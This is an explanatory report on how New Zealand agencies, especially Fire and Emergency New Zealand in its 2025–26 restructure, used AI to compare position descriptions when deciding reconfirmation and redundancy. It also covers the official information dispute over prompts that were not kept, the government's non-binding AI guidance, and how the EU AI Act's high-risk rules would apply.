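# Human oversight of AI in public-sector redundancy and reconfirmation decisions

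## How a restructure decides who keeps a job

A restructure is a planned change to an organisation's positions and reporting lines, and it often removes jobs. When a government agency restructures, it must decide which employees keep their jobs because the new position is nearly the same as the old one, which must compete for a place, and which lose their employment. For much of this work, a manager or human-resources adviser compares the position description of an existing job (the full written statement of its duties, skills, authority and reporting line) with the document for a proposed job and judges how far the two differ. Agencies have begun to give part of this reading to AI tools. A manager still makes the decision and has to answer for it, so the practical problem is how much that manager must personally read, check and understand for the decision to be fairly called a human one.

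New Zealand has an unusually exact vocabulary for restructuring. Fire and Emergency New Zealand (2025), the national fire service, published a plain-language glossary for staff during the restructure in which it used AI. The glossary defines most of the terms a newcomer needs.

### From proposal to final structure

The New Zealand Transport Agency's *Organisational Change Protocol 2024* (2024) requires a business case with a clear rationale before the agency proposes any change. The agency then drafts a new structure, showing which positions it would create and which it would disestablish, or remove.

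The next step is the position impact assessment, a documented comparison of a job in the new structure with the job or jobs it came from. Fire and Emergency's glossary lists the differences to look for: the role's place in the structure (its manager, the number of people it manages, its authority), the skills and knowledge it needs, the work processes, and the systems or tools that support it. NZTA calls the same exercise job matching. The glossary abbreviates the name to "PIA", which governments also use for a privacy impact assessment.

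The amount of change determines an employee's status, and here two words that sound like synonyms part company. An employee is *affected* if any of these things happens to their permanent position:

- it disappears;
- it changes significantly, through new accountabilities, different skills, or new terms such as pay, location or hours;
- the number of such positions falls.

An employee is *impacted*, rather than *affected*, if their job changes very little or if only the title or manager changes. An affected employee keeps that status until they get a permanent place in the new structure or leave through redundancy.

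Under the rule about numbers, people can be affected even if their work does not change. If five people do the same job and the new structure has room for three, all five are affected. The test applies only to a person's substantive (permanent) position, so whether someone on secondment is affected depends on the job they left. Definitions vary. NZTA sorts people into "affected" and "non-affected" and counts those whose jobs have only minor changes as non-affected.

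The agency then consults staff, as New Zealand law requires employers to do before they decide. Staff can challenge the reasons for the change as well as the details. At this stage Fire and Emergency gave staff position summaries, which briefly outlined the purpose, main responsibilities and skills of each proposed role. It planned to write full position descriptions only after settling the structure, but NZTA's protocol includes draft descriptions in the consultation pack. When a person or machine compares an old description with a new summary, a duty missing from the summary may have been removed from the job or may not have been written down yet.

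Restructure timetables can be tight. MBIE's *DDI Realignment 2024* (2024), a proposal from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment to reorganise its digital and data group, allowed nine weeks: consultation from 21 March to 12 April, a decision on 9 May and the new structure on 23 May. Fire and Emergency opened consultation on 12 November 2025 and at first told staff that ten days was "definitely enough time" to consider their feedback. It later extended consultation to 10 December at staff's request, and moved its decisions from 17 December to 29 January 2026. Software that compares documents in seconds would understandably appeal to a team on a schedule like that.

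The last step of this phase is deciding the final structure. At Fire and Emergency, the strategic leadership team weighs the feedback and the chief executive gives any final approval. The agency starts placing people in positions only after that.

### Putting people into positions

Reconfirmation comes first and places an employee, without competition, in a new position very similar to their current permanent one. Under Fire and Emergency's glossary, the two positions must have almost the same responsibilities, require the same skills, experience and abilities, and have the same employment terms. A job that differs only in its title or reporting line also qualifies.

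MBIE's *Change Process* treats a job as "very similar" if the work content changes by no more than 5%, the salary and other terms stay the same, and the location is the same or within a reasonable distance. The ministry does not say how to measure the 5%. If a position description lists twelve duties, replacing one changes the list by about 8%, so the job fails by a count of duties. It might pass easily by hours worked if the lost duty took an afternoon a month, but position descriptions often leave out how long duties take, so somebody has to supply that information from outside the document.

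When more people qualify for reconfirmation than there are positions, the agency runs a selection process. NZTA calls this "contestable reconfirmation". It wants objectively measurable criteria, such as skills, experience, education and past performance, and wants staff to have a chance to comment on them beforehand. *Key principles of managing change* (2024), guidance from the Public Service Commission, which oversees New Zealand's public service, also lets an employer use willingness to take voluntary redundancy as a criterion. Staff can face steep odds, as at Fire and Emergency, which proposed cutting eight of 13 recruitment roles, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025).

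Reassignment is for people whom the agency cannot reconfirm. Fire and Emergency reassigns someone when they are the only employee who suits a position, either with their existing skills or after a little retraining. If more than one person fits, they compete. MBIE again sets a percentage, allowing reassignment when the work content changes by up to 25%, but not to a higher-level job. If the content changes by more than that, the ministry treats the position as new and advertises it, considering affected staff first. NZTA's nearest equivalent is redeployment to a "suitable alternative position", which has no percentage limit.

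Redundancy, when employment ends because the employee's position is no longer needed, is the last step in all these procedures. An employer in New Zealand owes redundancy compensation if the employment agreement provides for it, according to the government guide *Getting redundancy support* on business.govt.nz. Two people who lose identical jobs at different agencies can therefore receive quite different amounts.

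### One employee, three outcomes

Suppose Ana is one of three training coordinators at Fire and Emergency. She earns $88,400 a year, or $1,700 a week, and has nine complete years of service.

In the mildest version, the new structure keeps three coordinators doing the same work under a different manager. Ana is impacted and the agency reconfirms her, with the same pay, terms and job security as before. She gets no redundancy compensation and cannot choose it, because Fire and Emergency New Zealand ruled out voluntary redundancy in this restructure. Its March 2026 collective agreement with the Public Service Association, the main public-sector union, leaves that option open for later restructures. At MBIE, an employee who turns down a suitable reconfirmation loses any entitlement to redundancy, and NZTA treats the refusal as a resignation.

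Now suppose three coordinator positions become two. Ana's duties are the same, but she is affected and has to compete for one of the two positions. If she gets one, she keeps her pay. Otherwise, she stays affected while the agency looks for another job for her. That job could pay less, because Fire and Emergency's protocol gives no salary protection in a job with a lower pay band. She can decline such an offer and keep her affected status. Whether she gets compensation depends on what other jobs the agency finds.

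In the third version the position goes and nothing suitable replaces it. Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Collective Employment Agreement* with the union, which ran from September 2022 to March 2025, set the payment at six weeks' salary for the first year of service and two weeks for each further complete year, up to 52 weeks. On that scale Ana receives

6 + (8 × 2) = 22 weeks' salary, or $37,400 before tax,

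with at least a month's notice. An employee reaches the 52-week ceiling after 24 years. The agreement has since expired, so the sum is an illustration and not a statement of what the agency pays now.

Ana can lose from a wrong comparison in either direction. If the assessor wrongly finds the new job very similar to the old one, the agency puts her into work she may not want or be trained for, and she can't get the $37,400. If the assessor wrongly finds a significant change, she has to fight for a job that should have been hers automatically. So an agency cannot protect staff just by telling its assessors, or its software, to lean towards "similar".

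### The nearest equivalents abroad

Other countries make the same decision under other names, and sometimes on other grounds. British employers use the terms "job matching" and "assimilation" into a new post. Cumbria Fire and Rescue Service's *Managing Change* covers assimilation, pay protection and redeployment. In Australia, the New South Wales fire service starts by assigning people to roles at their existing grade, according to the PSA, a state union separate from the New Zealand union of the same name. Australian federal agencies have their own procedure for excess employees.

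| Country | Procedure | How it works | Nearest New Zealand stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Job matching | The employer compares old and new posts and places staff in close matches; the rest compete or seek redeployment | Position impact assessment and reconfirmation |
| United States (federal) | Reduction in force | The agency groups interchangeable jobs, then ranks the people in them by tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance | Selection |
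| Canada (federal) | Selection for retention or lay-off | Managers assess people who do similar work at the same level, when some but not all must go | Selection |
| Australia (federal) | Excess-employee procedures | The agency identifies staff it no longer needs, then tries redeployment before retrenchment | Affected status, reassignment and redundancy |

The American system relies most on personnel records, but an agency still has to decide which jobs are interchangeable before it ranks anyone. That decision determines whom an employee competes against, and a tool that compares documents could play a part in it.

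### What a language model does with two documents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To compare two jobs, a user gives it a prompt containing an instruction, such as a request to list similarities and differences, and the text of both job descriptions. The software splits the prompt into word fragments called tokens, and the model processes them as one sequence, relating each token to others around it. It can therefore match "supervises four trainers" in one description with "leads the training team" in the other, which a word-by-word comparison would miss. The model then produces its output one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and the output so far. Because the software often picks among likely tokens with some randomness, two runs on the same documents can differ. The model has only the supplied text and its general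 training to work from. If Ana spends half her week on supervision but her description gives it one line among twelve, the input doesn't include how much of her time it takes. A user who asks for the percentage of change will probably get a number that looks like a measurement, but it is an estimate unless the model has calculated it from stated weights.

### AI as a reason and AI as a tool

Human oversight of redundancy decisions concerns the use of AI as a tool for working out whose job goes. Public argument about AI and government jobs is mostly about whether AI can do the work of the people who leave. An agency can use AI as a tool in a restructure without AI being the reason for the cuts, and the reverse is also possible. Fire and Emergency attributed its restructure to a new strategy and the first fall in its levy income for two decades, but it used AI during the process. A ministry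 could cut a thousand posts because it expects chatbots to answer the phones, and still compare every position description by hand.

New Zealand's national plan is relevant to the argument about the reasons for a restructure. In May 2026 the finance minister said about 8,700 staff would go by mid-2029. The government expected mergers, job cuts and greater use of AI to save $2.4 billion. In *As the Government sheds public servants and develops an AI workforce plan*, published by interest.co.nz, Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, called the faith in AI's reliability "an extraordinary claim". Yuvaraj also noted that people can be held accountable for their mistakes, and asked who would be liable when an AI tool makes one. That objection applies at least as strongly to a tool that helps choose who leaves.

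The target is a core public service of 55,000 full-time-equivalent positions. Tilo (2026), in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*, put the June 2026 workforce at 63,912, so the gap is now 8,912. Cabinet papers suggested that more than 11,000 existing positions might have to be cut, because recent budgets had also created some 2,400 new ones.

The election of 7 November 2026 left the plan's future uncertain. The governing coalition won 65 of 130 seats, according to the official count in NEWS WIRE's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026), and needs the support of the seven-member Opportunity Party to stay in office. A caretaker government was still in place in December, when Public Service Association's *Revealed* (2026) showed, from an official information response, that chief executives had orders to deliver final plans for cuts by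 27 November. The Public Service Commission says nobody has made any decisions, and has withheld the agencies' replies.

Individual restructures have gone ahead regardless. NEWS WIRE's *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election* (2026) reported that the new Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport proposed in October to shrink from 1,675 roles to 1,275 by April 2027, and that Labour said it would halt the plan. Four days after the election, the Commission itself proposed cutting the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which leads the public sector's use of digital technology, from 158 permanent roles to 113, according to union figures in NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026).

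The Dutch government announced a larger plan on 26 October 2026. It would cut 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15%, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The police and defence are exempt, but some ministries, inspectorates and agencies could lose as much as 60% of their staff. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) quotes Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, who doubts that the government will meet its targets, since renewed hiring followed earlier cuts.

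## What Fire and Emergency New Zealand did and disclosed

Almost everything the public knows about Fire and Emergency New Zealand's use of AI comes from one letter and one answer to a staff question. The agency worded the letter carefully, so its exact wording matters.

### The proposal and the staff question

On 12 November 2025, Fire and Emergency New Zealand opened consultation on a restructure that it estimated would affect around 700 roles and remove a net 140 positions. No frontline firefighter positions were among them. The changes were meant to cut annual costs by $50 million (RNZ, 2025), which is about 6% of the agency's 2024/25 revenue.

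The unions later took the agency to the Employment Relations Authority, New Zealand's employment tribunal. The Employment Relations Authority's *[2026] NZERA 161* (2026) describes how the agency developed the proposal. Each member of the executive team designed the changes for their own branch. Kerry Gregory, then chief executive, signed off each plan, and the board signed off the whole. External contractors helped manage the change and produce the consultation document.

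During consultation, someone asked the agency how it would identify the people eligible for reconfirmation, and how it would avoid missing anyone because it did not know their job description or what they actually did. The person also asked what tools it was using, suggesting "AI perhaps".

The agency replied that it had used AI tools "to help with wording comparison" for efficiency, because it had many roles to review. It said it had followed the government's AI framework and guidance on generative AI for public servants. This answered the question about tools, but the reply, in the surviving text, did not address the concern about the work people actually did, which is the harder problem for a tool that works only from documents.

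As for efficiency, if a careful comparison takes half an hour, 700 comparisons would take one adviser 350 hours, or nearly nine weeks. A team of ten could finish in a week. The total could be lower, because several people can share one position description.

### The request for prompts and outputs

The staff answer became public through an Official Information Act request that Quicken filed in March 2026 through FYI, a website that publishes such requests and their replies. In *genAI tools used in redundancy / re-structure / consultation process*, Quicken (2026) quoted the answer in full and asked for the prompts behind the "wording comparison" and the responses that the AI tools had generated.

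The agency did not start work on the request for weeks because it was already arguing with Quicken about whether she was entitled to make one. Section 12 of the Act limits requests to New Zealand citizens and permanent residents, people in the country, and companies incorporated or doing business there. The argument began on 2 March over an unrelated request, *Boarding house inspections*, in which Quicken sought fire-safety records for two Wellington hostels. The agency said it could not tell from her name and email address whether she was eligible, and suggested she send a copy of a passport, driver's licence or utility bill.

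Quicken refused. She cited guidance from the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about official information, that agencies should query eligibility only when they have a genuine need. She called the demand a chilling precedent and said she had seen no other agency do it. The agency answered that it usually asks when it cannot infer eligibility, and that the check had nothing to do with her or her subject. It also pointed out that the Ombudsman allows agencies to ask. Both quoted the guidance fairly, but they disagreed about whether an unfamiliar name on a public website amounts to a genuine need.

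They settled on a postmarked letter as proof. Quicken had offered to visit the agency's headquarters instead of writing, but the agency said it could not accommodate visits. She complained to the Ombudsman, and after one more exchange the agency declined to discuss the point further. The agency also delayed a third request, for its privacy policy and a list of its other policies, for the same reason.

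On 9 April Quicken wrote that an answer to the AI request had been due two days earlier. The agency replied that no letter had arrived and that the statutory response period would start when one did. She eventually handed a letter to the receptionist. The agency then logged the request as dated 29 April and answered on 27 May, exactly 20 working days later, which is the limit. By Quicken's count, the answer was seven weeks late.

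Nothing in the correspondence suggests that the agency raised eligibility to avoid a question about AI. The dispute over eligibility began before the AI request, and the agency also raised it in response to the hostels request.

### The letter of 27 May 2026

In its reply, Fire and Emergency New Zealand (2026) said it wished to "clarify and expand on" what it had told staff. It now described the tool as identifying similarities and differences between position descriptions. It wrote that the tool was "solely" an efficiency aid and did not make decisions or determine outcomes.

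The agency then outlined its usual procedure, in which someone compares the current and proposed position descriptions and completes a position impact assessment. Authorised managers use those assessments to make the final decisions. The agency called the assessments the formal record of the process and said it had prepared them for "relevant roles".

The agency had not saved the prompts or outputs, so it refused to supply them under section 18(e) of the Act, which covers documents that do not exist. Whether it should have saved them is a question of record-keeping law, but without them nobody outside the agency can see what staff asked the tool to do or what it produced.

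The second account also described the task more broadly. "Wording comparison" could mean little more than marking changed text, as a word processor does. Finding areas of similarity between two jobs requires some judgement about meaning and about which differences are worth listing.

### Did AI influence the decisions?

The agency told Quicken that AI tools "are not used to make or influence final employment decisions" and that managers base those decisions on the position impact assessments. But both the assessments and the AI comparison examine how an old job differs from a new one. The agency never explicitly said that its assessors worked from the AI output. However, it first mentioned the tool when staff asked how it would identify people for reconfirmation, and the comparison has no other obvious purpose.

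Both statements can be true if the assessors used the output only as a rough guide. An assessor might take the list of differences, read both documents in full anyway, remove what was wrong and add what was missing. The finding would then be the same as without the tool, so AI would have had no influence in the sense of changing the result. The manager would see only the finished assessment.

The statements conflict if the assessors relied on the list. Suppose the current position description for Ana, the training coordinator, gives her authority over a training budget, but the document for the new job does not. The tool leaves this difference off its list. The assessor, who has forty more comparisons to finish, records the jobs as very similar. The manager, who has the assessment but not the two documents, reconfirms her. The software's omission has then determined the outcome, even though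 people made every decision.

The agency used AI to save time, which counts somewhat against the more charitable reading, because an assessor who still reads every document in full saves less time than one who works from the list. This is far from conclusive, since a list of likely differences can also speed up a careful reader.

Another, more mundane explanation fits the dates. The agency had made no final decisions about the new structure when it wrote its letter, so AI could not yet have influenced any final reconfirmation decisions. The agency's sentence is in the present tense and reads like a statement of how the process is supposed to work. It may well describe the policy accurately, but in that case it is not evidence of what assessors did with the output.

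It also leaves out everything that came before a final decision. The day before consultation opened, the agency met privately with employees whose positions the proposal affected. Staff were invited the evening before the meetings, and witnesses told the Employment Relations Authority that recipients were very upset and assumed they were losing their jobs. If AI-assisted comparisons helped produce the list of affected positions, they had consequences for those people well before any manager made a final decision. The agency has not said whether it used the tool before or after drawing up the list.

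So the agency cannot now demonstrate its claim that AI had no influence. If AI helped staff compare documents and a named group of people checked the results, saying so would have been easier to defend.

### What the agency has not disclosed

The two accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the tool's effect.

- The agency has not named the tool. It wrote of "AI tools", in the plural, which could mean a general chatbot, an assistant built into office software or a specialist human-resources product.
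- It is not clear who ran the tool. Contractors worked on the proposal, so the person typing the prompts may not have been an employee.
- The number of comparisons is unknown. The figure of 700 counts the roles that the whole proposal touched, and the agency prepared assessments only for the "relevant" ones.
- The agency has described no accuracy check, such as having a person compare a sample of positions without the tool and counting the disagreements. After the consultation document came out, readers found errors in it and the agency issued an amendment, but no source connects those errors with AI.
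- It is uncertain which documents the tool compared.

The most important uncertainty is which documents the tool compared. In its letter, Fire and Emergency New Zealand referred to "position descriptions" on both sides of the comparison, but it had put off writing full descriptions until it settled the final structure, which it never did. New roles had only position summaries during consultation, some of them unfinished at the start, so for those roles the tool probably worked from a summary or an unpublished draft. The agency warned staff that a summary does not include every task or competency, so an unchanged job could look smaller on paper.

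It is also unclear what internal rules applied. Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *List of Fire and Emergency policies*, which it released in response to Quicken's third request, includes no policy with AI in its name. The list does include policies on acceptable use of technology and on managing information and records, either of which could contain rules about AI.

The position impact assessments could still become public. The agency says they exist, and Quicken did not ask for them. A reader with an assessment and the two documents it was based on could check whether the assessor had missed anything. Without the AI output, though, they could not tell whether a mistake began with the software or the assessor.

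### Other agencies

No other agency, in New Zealand or elsewhere, appears to have disclosed using AI to compare positions in a restructure, but this is weak evidence that none has. Official information requests about AI often ask which products an agency has approved, so agencies answer with lists of products. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) named Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, said it had authorised only Microsoft's Copilot. Most of these are general-purpose assistants, and anyone with access to one can paste in two position descriptions and ask for the differences. Fire and Emergency disclosed its use because a staff member asked about AI in a question about reconfirmation.

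### The end of the restructure

The agency had postponed its decisions from December to January. It then postponed them again, to 18 March 2026, according to *Wildfire prevention campaign now live*, a page of Fire and Emergency New Zealand staff notices. That same day, the Authority ruled that the agency had failed to consult the unions properly.

The agency accepted the ruling and spent the following months discussing the reasons for change with the unions. In early October the unions filed a new case. Fire and Emergency New Zealand (2026) said it was disappointed, that some of the unions opposed any structural change, and that its people needed the process to end after nearly eleven months.

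By then the agency was also losing Gregory, whom it had named to give any final approval. The internal affairs minister, Brooke van Velden, publicly withdrew her confidence in him in September, accusing him of withholding significant information from her for a year. He resigned on 23 October, as Xinhua's *New Zealand fire agency chief executive resigns* (2026) reported. The agency confirmed that a historical matter about its levy scheme had gone to the Serious Fraud Office.

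In mid-November the board dropped the restructure. Its chair, Raveen Jaduram, gave several reasons in an interview carried in SunLive's *Fire and Emergency axes restructure plans* (2026). Managers had designed the plan more than a year earlier, before Gregory resigned and before a parliamentary inquiry reported on the agency's fleet. Jaduram thought there were many other ways to save the money. He also wanted to rebuild trust with staff and unions, and said "trust has been broken" in the relationship with the firefighters' union. The union called off two planned ten-hour strikes.

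None of the reasons Jaduram gave concerned AI. The agency never placed anyone in the new structure, so there are no reconfirmation decisions to check against the AI-assisted comparisons. The agency may try again, because Jaduram called the restructure not appropriate "at this time", according to NZPFU's *FENZ DCE Prevention resigns* (2026), a statement from the firefighters' union.

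## Approving the tool and setting its limits

Before anyone uploads a position description, someone has to decide whether the agency may use AI for this work and what limits to set. Fire and Emergency New Zealand told its staff that it had followed the government's AI framework and the government's guidance on generative AI. Both documents are general and leave that decision to each agency.

### What to settle before the first upload

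An approval that reads "staff may use Copilot for HR work" is too loose, since it covers everything from fixing a comma to choosing who leaves. A useful approval for comparing positions would fit on a page, with six entries:

- Task: list every difference in duties, skills, authority and terms between two documents, quoting the relevant lines. Give no similarity score and no verdict.
- Data: the current position description and the approved draft of the new one. No names, CVs, performance reviews or leave records.
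- Tool: one named product, in the agency's own secure version, which the security team has certified.
- Owner: a named manager in the restructure team who can halt the work.
- Forbidden uses: recommending whom to reconfirm, scoring or ranking employees, and working from personal chatbot accounts.
- Stopping conditions: the tool misses a difference in authority or pay during a check, the supplier changes the model, or someone enters personal data.

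The data rule is hard to apply because a position description can identify someone without naming them. Ana, the training coordinator, shares her position description with two colleagues, so it doesn't single her out, but if only one person holds a job, everyone in the building can tell whose description it is. Digital.govt.nz's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025), the government's guidance on generative AI, also warns that details that look harmless can together identify someone. Digital.govt.nz's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a template for agencies to adapt, restricts entering customers' personal information into AI tools but has no matching rule for employees' information, so an agency can't solve this problem by copying it. The template does cover contractors, who worked on Fire and Emergency's proposal.

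The guidance recommends that each agency put a senior official, such as its chief digital officer, in charge of adopting generative AI. That official can judge whether a product is secure but is unlikely to know whether a dispatcher's job has really changed, so the restructure needs a separate owner. Suppliers also update their products often, so an agency that tests a tool in October may be running a different model in December. The guidance asks agencies to test new versions before rolling them out and to require suppliers, by contract, to give advance notice of material changes.

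A small pilot can give an agency good reason to drop a tool, but it can't justify letting assessors stop reading the documents. Suppose two advisers compare 30 pairs of documents by hand, and the tool finds every important difference they found. If the tool misses something in a proportion *p* of comparisons, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. A clean test of 30 is therefore still compatible with a miss in nearly one comparison in ten, or about 66 in 700. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 clean pairs, and by then the advisers would have done much of the work the tool was meant to save.

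### Four uses, from comparison to ranking

New Zealand has no official scale for these uses, so the grades here are a judgement.

| Use | Risk | What changes in law | What changes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing position descriptions without names | Moderate | The input is mostly about jobs, so privacy law has a small role unless one person holds the job | The assessor reads both documents and uses the list as a second look |
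| Drafting a position impact assessment | High | The draft enters the formal record, and the agency must defend its reasoning | The assessor records a finding before opening the draft |
| Recommending reconfirmation | Very high | The output concerns an identifiable employee, who gains rights over it | The manager must be able to reach and explain a different result |
| Ranking people | Severe | Discrimination law applies directly to the criteria and the scores | The agency needs personal records, validated criteria and bias tests |

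Moving from a comparison to a draft assessment is a bigger change than it may seem. Managers decide from the assessment, and a fluent draft already contains an answer. The assessor now has to look for faults in a finished text instead of finding the differences.

An employee has legal rights when an AI tool makes a recommendation about them. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, a paper from Victoria University of Wellington, point out that AI output about a person is personal information under the Privacy Act, so that person can ask to see it and have it corrected. The Official Information Act's right to reasons covers recommendations as well as decisions. On their reading, an explanation that is approximate or written afterwards doesn't satisfy that right. If a manager asked a language model why it had recommended against reconfirming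 Ana, the model would write a plausible account on the spot, which might have little to do with how it produced the recommendation.

Ranking staff requires information that the other uses don't, such as work histories and performance reviews. A model could rank someone lower because of an employment gap that was parental leave, and the agency would be accountable for it under the Human Rights Act. An agency should forbid the use of a general-purpose assistant to rank staff.

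The government's model policy is stricter than this grading. Its clause 27 bars AI tools from playing any material part in a decision that could harm an individual. Losing a job is a harm, so the clause seems to rule out drafting, recommending and ranking, and it rules out a bare comparison too if the assessor relies on it. An agency could object that the clause's examples, such as complaints and applications, are about dealings with the public, but the clause also covers any other interaction in which staff exercise discretion. The agency's stronger argument is that the template is optional, so it can remove the clause.

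### What the framework and the guidance ask for

Digital.govt.nz's *Public Service AI Framework* contains a vision, a work programme and five principles based on those of the OECD. The principles cover inclusive development, human-centred values, transparency, security and accountability. The framework also lists laws that agencies must respect when they use AI, including the Privacy Act, the Public Records Act and the Human Rights Act. The list omits the Employment Relations Act, which governs restructures.

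The generative AI guidance is more practical. Under it, agencies should assess the risk of each use and oversee riskier uses more closely. Security staff should certify a system before anyone uses it. The people accountable for a decision should have the authority and skills to make it, and should be able to explain what influenced them. When a system uses personal information, the agency should carry out a privacy impact assessment. In *Government releases guidance for the responsible use and adoption of Generative AI*, Keats and Maharaj (2025), two lawyers at the firm Bell Gully, interpret the guidance as calling for this assessment with any new generative AI system.

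In one scenario in the guidance, which resembles a restructure, a public servant wants AI help with a report that will inform an important decision about a community. Before starting, they enter the use in the agency's public register, noting what data went in and what the outputs were for. They then tell their manager which parts the AI wrote and confirm that they checked them. If Fire and Emergency had done the same for its position comparisons, it could have answered much of Quicken's request by pointing to the register.

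The advice is an awkward fit for employees whose jobs depend on an AI tool's output. Half of it comes under the heading of customer experience, and it discusses staff mainly as people who use AI.

### Whether any of this binds a Crown entity

Neither document is binding. The government encourages agencies to align with the framework but says "it's not binding", and much of the guidance consists of recommendations.

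Fire and Emergency is a Crown agent, a type of public body that has its own board and is legally separate from the ministries. Crown agents count as part of the public service only for certain parts of the Public Service Act, according to the Public Service Commission's *Public Service Legislation and Statutory Crown entities* (2020).

Ministers can impose requirements on Crown entities through a whole-of-government direction under section 107 of the Crown Entities Act. They gave one on information technology in 2014. Cabinet papers in the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government* (2026) show that two ministers planned to seek approval for another in early 2026, as part of a programme to centralise digital investment and procurement. Such a direction might determine which AI assistant Fire and Emergency buys without affecting what its HR team asks the assistant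 to do.

The Official Information Act, the Privacy Act and employment law apply to Fire and Emergency whether or not it accepts the guidance. Once an agency tells staff that it followed a voluntary standard, they can reasonably hold it to that standard.

### What critics say is missing

When the framework came out, *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI*, from ITP, New Zealand's professional body for IT workers, described it as a single PowerPoint slide with little supporting information. *The GCDO’s PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, a chapter of a later Victoria University paper, is more specific. It credits the framework (PSAIF) as a strategy but not as a set of instructions, and it faults the guidance (RAIG) for not explaining the duties under the Official Information Act and the Human Rights Act.

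Bocacao and colleagues find the same weakness in the Algorithm Charter, an older scheme that agencies signed voluntarily. It came with a toolkit for algorithm impact assessments, but nobody enforced it, and no agency has published a completed assessment. They want one manual to replace the overlapping documents, but no new law for government AI, because they think existing statutes already require good practice where the stakes are high.

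Fire and Emergency's case counts somewhat against that last view. The Official Information Act gave Quicken the right to ask for the prompts, but the agency hadn't kept them. Statutes of this sort mostly help after someone complains or asks for information, whereas an approval step comes before the harm. In New Zealand, that step is voluntary.

The most obvious gap is assurance, meaning an independent check that an agency's controls work. In February 2025 the government said it was developing an assurance regime for AI. Digital.govt.nz's current *Overview* of the guidance lists an assurance model as still to come, and its *About the AI Toolkit* lists only two resources, the policy template and advice on records. Another gap is public registers of AI systems. *The next phase of public sector AI*, from the Institute of Directors, suggests that larger agencies consider publishing a register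 by the end of 2026, listing each system's accountable owner, risk tier and assurance status.

The Public Service Commission has proposed shrinking the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which is responsible for finishing this work. The agency took over the Government Chief Digital Officer's work in April 2026. NEWS WIRE reported, from union figures, that 24 of its permanent roles were already vacant and that its fixed-term positions would fall from 14 to one. Consultation closed on 2 December, and the new structure should be in place by mid-April 2027.

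The cuts need not weaken AI oversight. Under the proposal, the agency would stop running digital services and concentrate on advice and guidance. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a government review in July had recommended a narrower role that still included standards and assurance. But a team that is being restructured seems unlikely to deliver a long-promised assurance model quickly.

### An approval process in use

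The Ministry of Disabled People – Whaikaha shows that a small agency can build its own rules and approval process for AI. It released both in June in reply to an official information request (Ministry of Disabled People - Whaikaha, 2026). The much larger Ministry of Social Development, which provides Whaikaha's IT services, checks a product's security, privacy, human rights and ethics before certifying it. Whaikaha then approves each use. Microsoft's Copilot has passed certification, but Whaikaha's staff may use it only for approved purposes, and any fundamentally different use needs a new approval.

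Who approves depends on the risk:

- Level 1 (minor): the manager who owns the system or the business process.
- Level 2 (moderate): the deputy chief executive for strategy and one other member of the leadership team.
- Levels 3 and 4 (major and severe): the whole leadership team, including the chief executive.

The approvers must confirm that someone has reviewed the use for bias and cultural safety, and that a named staff member will check outputs before external use. After launch, the ministry monitors the tool, logs its risks centrally and reports to its leaders every six to 12 months. The rules are mandatory, and the ministry may treat breaking them as a breach of the public service code of conduct.

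In June the ministry listed 16 AI assistants as approved or in development, none above level 2. One of them drafts letters about employment terms using templates and employee data, and the ministry rated it moderate. A position comparison needs less personal data, but its mistakes are worse. An employee will probably notice the wrong salary in a letter, but nobody may ever notice a duty missing from a list of differences. Level 3 seems a fairer rating for comparisons that feed into reconfirmation.

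Some parts of the process would need changing for a restructure. Six months is too long to wait for a first report, given that MBIE planned to go from proposal to new structure in nine weeks. For internal work, it can be enough to tell a manager about the AI, so the employee whose job is being compared may not be told. Approval by senior staff also doesn't ensure independence. At Fire and Emergency, level 3 approval would have come from the executives who had each designed the changes to their own branch.

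### The European Union's test

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies these uses by risk. It doesn't apply to a New Zealand agency comparing its own jobs, but its test is more developed than any in the New Zealand guidance.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI intended for decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier intended, and no supplier markets a general chatbot for choosing redundancies. But under Article 25, an agency that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties.

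Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
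- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks employees on their records is therefore always high-risk, even if a manager reviews every name.

There is a good case that comparing two unnamed documents is exempt. The comparison doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't profiling. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give text processing, translation and indexing as examples of preparatory work, and listing the differences between two documents seems similar. A person still has to judge whether the jobs are close enough for reconfirmation.

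The argument against is that comparing the jobs is most of the assessment. Once an assessor accepts that only two minor duties have changed, reconfirmation follows almost automatically, whereas indexing a file doesn't decide anything. Choosing which differences to report also takes judgement, so the task is hardly procedural. If the assessor works from the list alone, the list materially influences the outcome, however the agency describes it.

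Whether the tool qualifies for an exemption probably depends on how the agency sets up the work. A list of quoted differences should qualify if the assessor also reads both documents, but a label such as "92% similar" or "suitable for reconfirmation" probably shouldn't. The safest arrangement, though it saves the least time, is for the assessor to finish first and then run the tool to check for anything missed, because that fits the exemption for improving completed human work.

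Suppliers who rely on the exemption must document their reasoning before they put the system on the market, and they must also register the system. A public body that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's logs, assess its effect on fundamental rights, notify workers and assign competent people to oversee it.

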